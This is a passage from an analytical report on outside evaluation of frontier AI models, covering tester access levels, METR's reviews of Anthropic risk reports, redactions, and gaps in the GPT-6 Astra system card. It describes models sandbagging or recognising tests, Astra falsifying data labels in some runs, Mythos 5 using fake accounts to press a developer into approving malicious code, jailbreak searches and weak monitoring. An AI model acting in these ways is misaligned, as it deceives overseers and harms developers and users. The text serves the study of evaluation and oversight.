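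| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its reasoning traces, switch filters off, and test a version that does not refuse | The standing instructions it runs under, its tools, how its safeguards work, and brief statements about internal results | Basic assurance: testers found obvious weaknesses, or found none with ordinary questioning |
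| AL2 | Fine-tune it on their own data, see the probability it gives each possible next word, and see the filters' scores | The methods behind the internal results, and the settings used in the released product | A closer estimate of the most the model can do, and of how its safeguards stand up to targeted attacks |
| AL3 | Read and alter its internal activity, and fine-tune it towards any goal they define | Full internal reports and transcripts, details of the training data, and filter thresholds | Whether it has hidden abilities or behaviours, and whether the developer's claims match its records |

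Even AL1 gives testers far more access than customers get. The public product has refusals and filters on, so testers need a version without either to support a capability claim.

AL2 makes rare behaviour much easier to measure because testers can see the model's word probabilities. By the rule of three, testers who only sample answers need about 30,000 tries without a particular dangerous answer to show that the model gives it no more than once in 10,000 tries. With AL2, they can multiply the probabilities of the words in that answer to calculate its chance directly. The calculation covers only the wording they thought to check, so they still need to sample to find answers that nobody predicted.

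Fine-tuning matters because safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. If a model still fails after testers have trained it to try, the failure is better evidence that the ability is absent. A success is harder to interpret, because the training examples may have taught the model the skill.

The case for AL3 is the least tested. Researchers have used internal access to find harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in openly published models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. They based the three levels on published reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and ran no experiment to measure how much each level changes the results. Deeper access plausibly gives more accurate results, but nobody knows by how much.

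Documents about a model are not a substitute for access to it. A tester who has read everything about a model's training may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, if the only way to look for it is to guess the trigger. Documents also take time to use, so they are of little use to a team with one week. Some information reassures readers without giving them evidence. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which is useful to know but doesn't let METR check those results.

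### What Apollo found in GPT-5.5's reasoning

AL1 includes reasoning traces, and a test by Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deception in AI models, shows how much they can change the interpretation of a result. Apollo checked whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or give wrong answers on purpose, when high scores might lead the developer to block its release or remove its knowledge through unlearning.

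GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. OpenAI reports that it scored 100% on both versions of a question-answering test and 99.6% on a test of strategic deception. Evaluators who had only these answers would have reported that the model did its best even when that would put it at a disadvantage. Most readers would have assumed that GPT-5.5 behaves this way when it believes the stakes are real.

Apollo also read the reasoning traces. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 52% of the samples where the model had a reason to underperform. In comparison samples without that reason, the figure was 0%. This difference makes it unlikely that Apollo's reviewers were reading suspicion into every trace. It also suggests that the test's threat of unlearning made the model suspicious.

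The traces leave open two explanations for the good scores. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have realised that sandbagging was what the testers were looking for. The numbers favour the first explanation more than the 52% suggests. Take 1,000 samples, of which 520 show suspicion and 480 do not. If the model had behaved well only when it showed suspicion, it would have scored about 52%. At 99.6% it got four wrong, and even if all four were among the 480, it still answered more than 99% of the unsuspecting samples correctly. (This assumes that suspicion was equally common in each test.)

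Some doubt remains because a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and a reader of the trace would then count the sample as unsuspecting. The fair conclusion is that GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in a situation that it recognised as a test at least half the time. That is weaker than the conclusion from the answers alone, but still useful.

OpenAI says METR and Apollo have had access to reasoning traces for its evaluations since GPT-5, but access to traces does not guarantee time to study them. Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and raised a similar concern about the low rates of deception it measured.

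### When more hours of the same test stop helping

Running ten times as many samples would have given Apollo a more precise figure than 52%, but it would not have shown how GPT-5.5 behaves when it detects no sign of a test. The same limit applies to any test that a model can recognise and deliberately fail.

The formula for null results shows how the limit works. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of models have a dangerous ability. Suppose also that half of those models hide it whenever they face this kind of test, and that in the other half, each 40 hours of work has a 60% chance of finding the ability if earlier work missed it. The right-hand column of the table assumes that the testers can also fine-tune the model, and that this stops half of the hiding models from hiding.

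| Hours of testing, all without success | Chance the ability exists: queries only | Chance the ability exists: with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 40 | 23% | 19% |
| 80 | 20% | 14% |
| 160 | 18% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 18% | 10% |

With queries alone, no amount of work brings the figure below about 18%, because queries don't rule out models that hide the ability. Eighty hours with fine-tuning lower it further than unlimited hours without it. The inputs are invented, and nobody knows what share of models would hide an ability or how often fine-tuning would stop them. But whenever some models hide abilities, the total hours overstate what the test has ruled out, and past a certain point testers would do better to ask for different access than for more time.

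Tests that a model won't recognise as tests are hard to build, and testers may disagree about whether they have succeeded. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were being tested. Repeating the evaluation would produce more good behaviour without resolving that disagreement. To make progress, testers would need scenarios that the models cannot distinguish from real work, or a way to tell from the models' internal activity whether they had recognised the test.

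### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Companies also use outside evaluators to check their overall argument that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

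In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they relied on Anthropic's account of its own tests and monitoring. They still saw more than the public did, because Anthropic had left some material out of the published version.

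The internal version of the report contained examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the published report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake. Readers of METR's review know to lower their opinion, but they can't see the examples, so they have to trust METR about how much.

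METR's best guess was still that the risk had been low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on their safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion will not hold for long, because the argument from limited capabilities weakens with each more capable model. Good evidence of alignment, or monitoring that reliably caught bad behaviour, would have supported a conclusion that carried over better to the next release.

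Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic itself acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. In either case, a dangerous model could produce much the same test results as a safe one.

The formula for null results explains how METR could agree that the risk was low while doubting the methods. METR started with a low probability of catastrophe (p) because the models were limited, and thought the methods had a low or unknown chance (q) of revealing a problem. Under those conditions, the clean results add little to what METR already believed. A reader who heard only that an independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic would wrongly attribute the reassurance to the tests rather than to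 the models' limits.

METR's reasoning also has a weak point, because its evidence that a model is not very capable comes partly from capability tests, and a model that sandbags would do badly on those too. Everyday use provides a separate check, since a model that hid a useful ability from testers would also have to hide it from the many users who would benefit from it. This check works better for ordinary skills such as programming than for the ability to act unnoticed.

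### What deeper access revealed in November

METR carried out the October review under the old terms. On 15 October, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms that would give six METR staff access like that of employees. METR had seen non-public material in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft with and without redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, discusses what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. An evaluator who has both versions can tell readers whether the missing parts would have changed their overall impression.

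In November METR published two reports from a deeper investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

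METR could state that conclusion freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it. A second opinion from other scientists would be most useful for this kind of evidence, but they can't give one without seeing it.

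Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, but it had shown METR far less than it did for the November review, so it had little secret material to remove. The absence of redactions therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic was more open in October. The November conclusions rest on better evidence, but readers can check less of it.

### Who could publish what in 2026

Between February and November 2026, METR and others worked inside AI companies under very different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed whether AI agents that the companies used internally might act against their developers' wishes. A company could leave the pilot without the public learning that it had taken part.

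Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the October arrangement. Anthropic cannot veto the METR team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations work within agreed scopes and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

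| Arrangement | Scope | Redactions | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot, February to March | Internal AI agents at four companies | METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions | METR published, but companies could withdraw silently |
| METR's misalignment review, October | One section of Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could redact any part, and redacted none | Anthropic could veto |
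| METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Risk assessment with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | Agreed separately with each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |

A redaction can be narrow, in that it removes only confidential facts, and still take away most of what a reader needs if the important facts are confidential. For the November assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its redactions covered most of the key evidence.

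The right to disclose that redactions were made therefore matters as much as the limits on making them. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

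### How permission filters what readers see

An evaluator works inside a company by invitation, and the powers the company keeps can suppress unwelcome findings at different stages. The agreed scope can keep testers away from a problem. If they do find one, the company can redact the evidence, delay the finding until the model is in use, or veto the whole report. If the engagement ends without public notice, outsiders may never learn that there was an assessment.

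Letting companies leave silently distorts the overall picture even if everything published is accurate. Suppose that 20 companies join such assessments and evaluators find serious problems at six of them, or 30%. If three of the six leave silently, readers see 17 companies, of which three have serious problems, or 18%. Readers of a list of four participants likewise cannot know whether there was a fifth. Without the option to leave silently, companies may refuse to join an untried exercise, and readers would then learn nothing about any of them. That is a reasonable argument for allowing it in a pilot, but a much weaker one for a routine check, where the companies with the worst results have the most reason to leave.

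A veto over publication has a similar effect, even if nobody uses it. Anthropic let the critical October review appear, which counts in its favour. But when a company holds a veto, the lack of a critical report on another model is not evidence that the evaluator was satisfied.

Evaluators may also soften their findings so that the company will invite them back. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too closely tied to Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

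METR's published reviews answer part of this criticism. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and in October and November it published further disagreements. An evaluator concerned only with protecting its access probably would not have written these reviews. But readers cannot compare them with what METR would have written if it had a legal right to that access. Gyges's point about authority also still holds. He wrote in September, before Anthropic announced the terms, but the company that METR is assessing still sets them.

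Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but she thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can reach their own conclusions and tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. The November assessment falls well short of this standard, although METR did not choose the redactions. Cotra expects redactions and limited staff time to rule out perfect transparency.

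### Developers' reasons for limiting access, and the replies

Developers have good reasons to withhold some access and information. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A tester who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learns how to get past them, and notes on how to do so would help an attacker. A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack. According to Charnock and colleagues, even the word probabilities that come with AL2 can reveal details of a model's size and design. People who assess several companies may also unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

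Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key it used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A developer could fairly cite these incidents when deciding what to send to an outside organisation.

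A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and still let testers fine-tune the model or examine parts of its internal activity through a controlled connection. It can give them accounts that expire, limit each person to what the work requires, and log everything they open. It can show them documents in a supervised reading room, as other industries do. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies. They are less confident about AL3, because internal activity and training signals reveal more about a model's design and some of the tools for protecting this information are still slow and awkward to use.

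Developers also point to the work of setting up accounts, answering questions and supervising testers, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would reduce negotiation, and a single staff member to coordinate each evaluation. A longer evaluation can also delay the release, or the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. Deeper access partly compensates for a short evaluation, since word probabilities give a precise answer from fewer samples. But it cannot replace the rounds of testing and repair that METR missed in its short evaluations of o1 and o3.

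These replies deal with leaks from the evaluator, but they do little about Anthropic's stated reason for its November redactions, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen that information, and Anthropic objected to everyone else seeing it. The best evidence of how much AI is speeding up a company's research may describe the methods that a competitor would like to copy. Cotra points out that companies also learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally difficult. Redactions may therefore keep useful safety methods from other developers along with the commercial secrets, and only the company and its evaluator can judge whether that has happened.

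## What developers disclose in their system cards

Most readers see only the system card, not an evaluator's notes or the private version of a risk report, so what they can infer from a test depends on how much of the testing effort the developer describes in the card.

### The 2025 baseline

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this context earlier reports gave. They read 25 papers on AI auditing and evaluation, interviewed ten practitioners, and drew up a template they call an audit card. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. The entry on access and resources includes whether testers could see inside the model, whether its safeguards were on, and how much computing, time and money they had. Throughout the card, the writers should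 justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A developer can put all this in its system card instead of a separate document.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each report 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The average score for access and resources was 0.35. Only 7 of the 20 reports included any such information, and each of those scored 1. Four of the seven came from developers: two papers on Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini. The other three came from METR and government institutes. The reports by Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek in the sample all scored 0 on this subject.

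Of 21 governance frameworks, only the EU's rules and an international scientific report on AI safety required or recommended that evaluators disclose their access and resources. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all scored 0 on this point. Of the 25 research papers, 12 recommended reporting the level of access, but only four mentioned how much computing power the auditors had. Staufer and colleagues' initial list of 24 details had no entry for hours or days, although the finished template includes time.

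The study gives a single score for access and resources, so a report could score 1 by describing the testers' access without stating any hours or budget. Fewer than seven reports may therefore have disclosed hours or budgets. The scores measure how fully a report describes the testing, not how good the testing was. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. The researchers chose the 20 reports rather than sampling them at random, and some, such as Meta's Llama 3 paper, mainly introduce a model. The newest report is from February 2025.

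### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised that the system card would give more details of its safety testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, often reports automated tests well. For ExploitGym, a set of 869 challenges in turning known software flaws into working attacks, it shows how the success rate changes with the number of tokens the model produces. For jailbreaks over several turns of conversation, it shows how often the model resists every attack as the attacker gets more attempts. OpenAI also simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious flags for misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

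OpenAI gives much less detail about outside testers and long investigations. The table compares four pieces of work on computer security. In the first, OpenAI's experts directed Astra to attack a web browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. The second is a set of capability tests by Irregular. The last two are searches for jailbreaks in both computer security and biology.

| Detail | Browser and kernel attacks | Irregular's tests | OpenAI's automated jailbreak search | Four outside firms' jailbreak search |
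|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and hours | Partly stated: internal experts, number not given | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated: four firms, no headcount or hours |
| Expertise | Partly stated: security experts who only supervised | Partly stated: specialist security company | Partly stated: internal red team | Partly stated: experience with OpenAI's safeguards |
| Calendar time | **Stated: 29 + 12 hours (browser), within 12 hours (kernel)** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
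| Token or computing budget | Partly stated: up to 64 subagents, no token count | Not stated | Partly stated: 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | Not stated |
| Attempts | Partly stated: "several" evaluations, two described | Partly stated: 258 challenges, repeats not given | Not stated | Not stated |
| Model version and safeguards | Partly stated: Astra in OpenAI's coding harness, safeguards not described | Partly stated: Astra, safeguards not described | Partly stated: safeguards on, exact version not given | Partly stated: safeguards on, exact version not given |
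| Money | Not stated | Partly stated: a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per success | Not stated | Not stated |

Only one of the 28 cells is fully stated. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that 36 virologists, 19 scientists and 12 other specialists set the human scores for three biology tests, and that it surveyed 14 outside experts about its thresholds, so a general reluctance to count people doesn't explain the gaps. Staufer and colleagues similarly noticed in 2025 that the few reports that described contracts tended to describe those of the people who provided human baselines, not those of the auditors.

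Fuller disclosure is possible. Published accounts of AISI's Zero Energy test give the number of runs, the median time and cost of a run, and whether the safeguards were on.

The version tested matters because developers now release the same model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of one model, of which Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2. If Fable fails a hacking test, its safeguards may be the reason, so the failure is weak evidence of what a Mythos user could do.

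The way a developer counts refusals can decide whether a score crosses a threshold. On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%. When OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete safe answers as successes, the score was 90%. A system card that gave only the first figure would have shown Astra below the threshold.

### Apollo's three-day test

Apollo's test of Astra for deception and sabotage is better documented. Apollo had three days and used six simulated settings. For two of the days it had fast access to a near-final version of the model and could read the model's reasoning. In one setting, Astra helped with research on the welfare of AI models and had an opportunity to falsify data labels. It falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained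 how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

From these counts, a reader can calculate with 95% confidence that Astra's rate in this setting was between 0.10% and 0.27%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's was between about 27% and 46%. A hundred runs of the older model were therefore enough to establish a difference. The explanation in the prompt also affected Astra's rate. If it had made no difference, each of the 17 falsifications would have had a one-in-three chance of falling among the 10,000 ordinary runs, and the chance of all 17 falling there would have been about 1 in 129 million.

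The other details show why readers should not take 0.17% as a measure of Astra's general honesty. Two days of fast access are enough for tens of thousands of runs, but not for many rounds of redesigning the scenarios. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

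OpenAI was less specific about AISI's tests of whether monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. It reports that AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent, but it does not say how many days AISI had. Readers therefore cannot tell how much less weight to give the results.

### Four firms that found no jailbreak

Four private red-teaming firms also tried to jailbreak Astra. None found an attack that unlocked behaviour OpenAI's policies block and left the model able to do the task well, as OpenAI's criteria required. OpenAI says the testers knew its safeguards from earlier launches, combined human work with automated tools, and used a special interface that showed which layer had blocked an attack. An ordinary attacker would not have that feedback. But OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many people they assigned, how long those people worked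 or how many attacks they tried.

The result leaves open whether Astra has a serious jailbreak, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. OpenAI did not report how long the testers searched without finding one, which readers need to know to judge whether it succeeded.

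OpenAI's wording would fit whether each firm spent 10 hours or 500, but the two would support different conclusions. If each spent 10 hours, the 40 hours in total without a success would imply, with 95% confidence, that similar testers would need at least 13 hours on average to succeed, again assuming a constant chance of success. A determined hobbyist could put in that much time over a weekend. If each spent 500 hours, the minimum would be about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

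The order of events is missing too. OpenAI's own search found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then put countermeasures in place. If the four firms started after that, their failure is some evidence that the countermeasures worked. If they started earlier, they may have missed weaknesses that OpenAI's search found, which would suggest that their testing was not very sensitive. (OpenAI's searchers could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and the jailbreaks they found may not have met the criteria set for the firms.)

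The computing figure for OpenAI's search is more informative. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours, or the work of 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for more than eight days. This counts only the computing used by Astra, not by the models attacking it. The search was clearly substantial, but GPU-hours cannot be converted into attempts without knowing how long each attempt was, and OpenAI does not say how much searching it took to find each jailbreak.

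### Two tests of hardened software

The card also reports a null result that reads differently when compared with another test. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, and it broke into both. They supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. The kernel attack took less than 12 hours. Astra could use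 up to 64 subagents (additional agents working in parallel), so the 41 hours spent on the browser attack may have amounted to as many as 2,624 agent-hours.

Even by itself, Irregular's result of zero successes on seven challenges is compatible with a success rate of up to 35% on challenges of that kind, but someone who saw only that result might have concluded that Astra couldn't defeat hardened software. Different amounts of effort may explain why the two tests disagree, but OpenAI does not report Irregular's time or token limits, so a reader can't confirm this. Irregular's tests also had no public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web, and the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened".

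The browser attack proves that the model can carry out such an attack, but to judge the danger, a reader would also want to know how much it cost. The 41 hours and 64 subagents don't show whether an attacker would need $1,000 or $100,000 to repeat it.

### Would the card look different if the testing had missed the problem?

Critics argued in 2025 that a system card would look the same even if the testing had missed a problem. The account of the four firms is open to this criticism because it could describe either a week of expert work or a single afternoon.

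Two corrections further support the criticism. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 at first gave a limit of one million tokens for one test. Six days after publication, Anthropic changed this to "an unlimited token budget". Readers of the original cards had little chance of noticing either error.

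Anthropic's correction changes what the result means. Without the limit, a reader can no longer attribute a failure to too few tokens, and a success may have used far more tokens than it seemed. Anthropic could make this correction only because it had stated a budget.

The criticism does not apply equally to every test, because some details are hard to report without having looked closely. OpenAI's staff read transcripts of a protein test in which the model had to pick out the molecules that would bind to a target. They found that some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name in the test environment that there was only one right answer. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. On ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to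 exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI could not have reported these problems without reading its transcripts, so the reports are indirect evidence of effort. They are weaker evidence than a count of hours spent, because the developer chooses which problems to mention.

General warnings do not answer the criticism. On 9 September, OpenAI added a statement that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. This is true however thorough the testing was, so it does not help a reader tell a thorough test from a hasty one.

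### The promise to match threat actors' resources

In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI promises to scale elicitation to the resources of threat actors. The actors named in the Astra card include well-resourced attackers and smaller operations in cybersecurity, and range from lone individuals to state programmes in biology. But OpenAI does not say how much money, time or computing power it assumes any of them would have, so outsiders cannot check whether its elicitation matched those resources.

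This gap hardly affects the conclusion in cybersecurity, because OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, and more elicitation could not have moved the model any higher. The gap matters more in biology, where OpenAI classed Astra as High but not Critical because the model fell short of the thresholds on all four tests of advanced biological design.

| Biological design test | Astra's best reported score | Threshold |
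|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether modified viral shells will package properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI did some of what its framework promises. It also used a version of the model trained not to refuse on at least three of the four tests, and supplied programming tools and specialised biology models on some. But it does not report the token budget, the number of attempts or the hours its staff spent improving the setup for these tests. At the Critical level, the threat actor is an expert trying to create a new pathogen, and such a person might spend months working to get the best possible results from a model.

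OpenAI says that its capability results are lower bounds, and that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal greater capability. This matters most when the margin is small. On the viral shell test, Astra fell only 12% short of the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, almost the same as Astra. The similar scores may mean that the test data limit how well any model can do, or that the same weakness in the setup held both models back. Only the first explanation would be reassuring. Plotting scores against elicitation effort would help to decide between them. OpenAI also calls the thresholds preliminary, so even a wide margin would not be conclusive.

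OpenAI was more open about a limit in its test of whether Astra could do AI research. Astra had one chip and five hours to improve a small language model, and OpenAI states that the full version of the test allows ten hours. Readers can therefore tell that the score may understate what Astra could do in ten hours.

### Total spending on safety testing

OpenAI does not disclose the total money, staff time or computing it spent on testing Astra. The closest figure is the 200,000 GPU-hours, which it describes as a partial accounting. At an assumed $1.50 per GPU-hour, that would be $300,000, about a sixth of the cost of the trial with 153 novices. The total cost must be higher, since it would also include the attacking models, the staff, the outside firms and every other test.

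A company's total spending on safety testing would show how seriously it takes testing, especially alongside what it spent on developing the model. The total would be less useful for interpreting any one result, because a company could spend millions on automated tests of ordinary refusals and almost nothing on biology, and the total would not show the difference. Totals are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI says its newer automated attackers, such as GPT-Red, test more effectively for the same amount of computing, so the same budget could pay for better testing each year.

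### Why developers leave details out

Developers omit some details to protect people. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system and the details of how the attacks worked because users might still be running unpatched versions. It showed its scenarios for biological attacks to selected outsiders but did not publish them. The public account of its safeguards summarises a longer internal report that contains information attackers could use.

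These are good reasons for withholding methods, but they do not explain why OpenAI left out the number of testers or the hours they worked. An attacker who learned that four firms had spent 400 hours looking for a jailbreak without success would be no closer to finding one. The figure might help the attacker decide whether to try, and a large one could be a deterrent. A very small figure would be more useful to an attacker, but customers and regulators would also have the most need to know it.

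The interviews by Staufer and colleagues suggest more ordinary reasons for not reporting effort. One interviewee, who develops and reports on evaluations, said that writers may lack time or may think the technical description is enough to show the quality of the work. The interviewee also said that time and other resources are often hard to measure in a chaotic situation. This difficulty is understandable when staff move between several tests in the weeks before a launch. It is a weaker excuse for outside firms, which usually have start and end dates, and for automated tests, where software can count the tokens and attempts.

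Contracts may also restrict what testers can reveal, and some testers may not want their names published. Staufer and colleagues suggest describing testers' backgrounds anonymously and as a group, and redacting sensitive details. They also accept that thorough reporting takes time away from testing, which is hardest on small organisations. Filling in the seven rows of the table above would take much less work than a complete audit card.

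Readers also have little means of checking the figures developers publish. If readers treat long hours as a sign of quality, developers will have a reason to count hours generously or assign people to unproductive work. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that verification is difficult and note that other fields handle it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Even an unchecked figure has some value, because a tester who was there or an auditor with access to the records could later show that it was false.

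## Proposed standards for reporting effort

Most of what the GPT-6 Astra card leaves out would fit in a short paragraph beside each result. Since August 2025, several groups have drawn up lists of what evaluators should report. The lists cover computing and repeated runs fairly well, but they contain much less about the hours people work.

### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The team, which included staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist when writing a system card, and outsiders can use them to grade one. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not red teaming or trials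 with human participants.

A system card earns half a point for giving the minimum information on a criterion and a full point for giving more. Four criteria deal directly with effort.

| Subject | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get past safeguards | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to bypass them | Also how rigorous the attempts were, "e.g. in time spent" |
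| Elicitation | The prompts, tools, harness and sampling methods | Also the methods in detail, with limits on tokens or time |
| Repeated runs | A measure of statistical uncertainty | Also the number of runs |
| Interpreting the results | Some statement of how long the safety team had before release | A rough figure, such as dates or a number of days |

McCaslin and colleagues give person-hours only as an example of how to describe attacks on safeguards, so a developer could earn every point without reporting them. But they include hours in the sample answers they wrote for developers to imitate. In one, an internal red team develops its attacks "over 6 weeks (240 person-hours in total)". A reader needs both figures, because six weeks suggests a sizeable project, but 240 hours over six weeks is one person working full-time.

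The fourth criterion covers the time between the end of testing and the model's release, which the other proposals omit. In the example answer, testing ends on 23 December, the evaluation team discusses the results from 1 to 15 January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. To earn the full point, a developer would have to disclose how long it allowed for discussion, even if that was only an afternoon.

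Like the audit-card scores, the grade measures the reporting, not the quality of the test, so the standard alone is not much use for judging whether a model is safe.

Readers also need to know more than how much effort went into a test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which designed the test, asked them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden a real improvement, which reporting the hours or tokens spent would not have revealed.

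### Withholding details without losing the evidence

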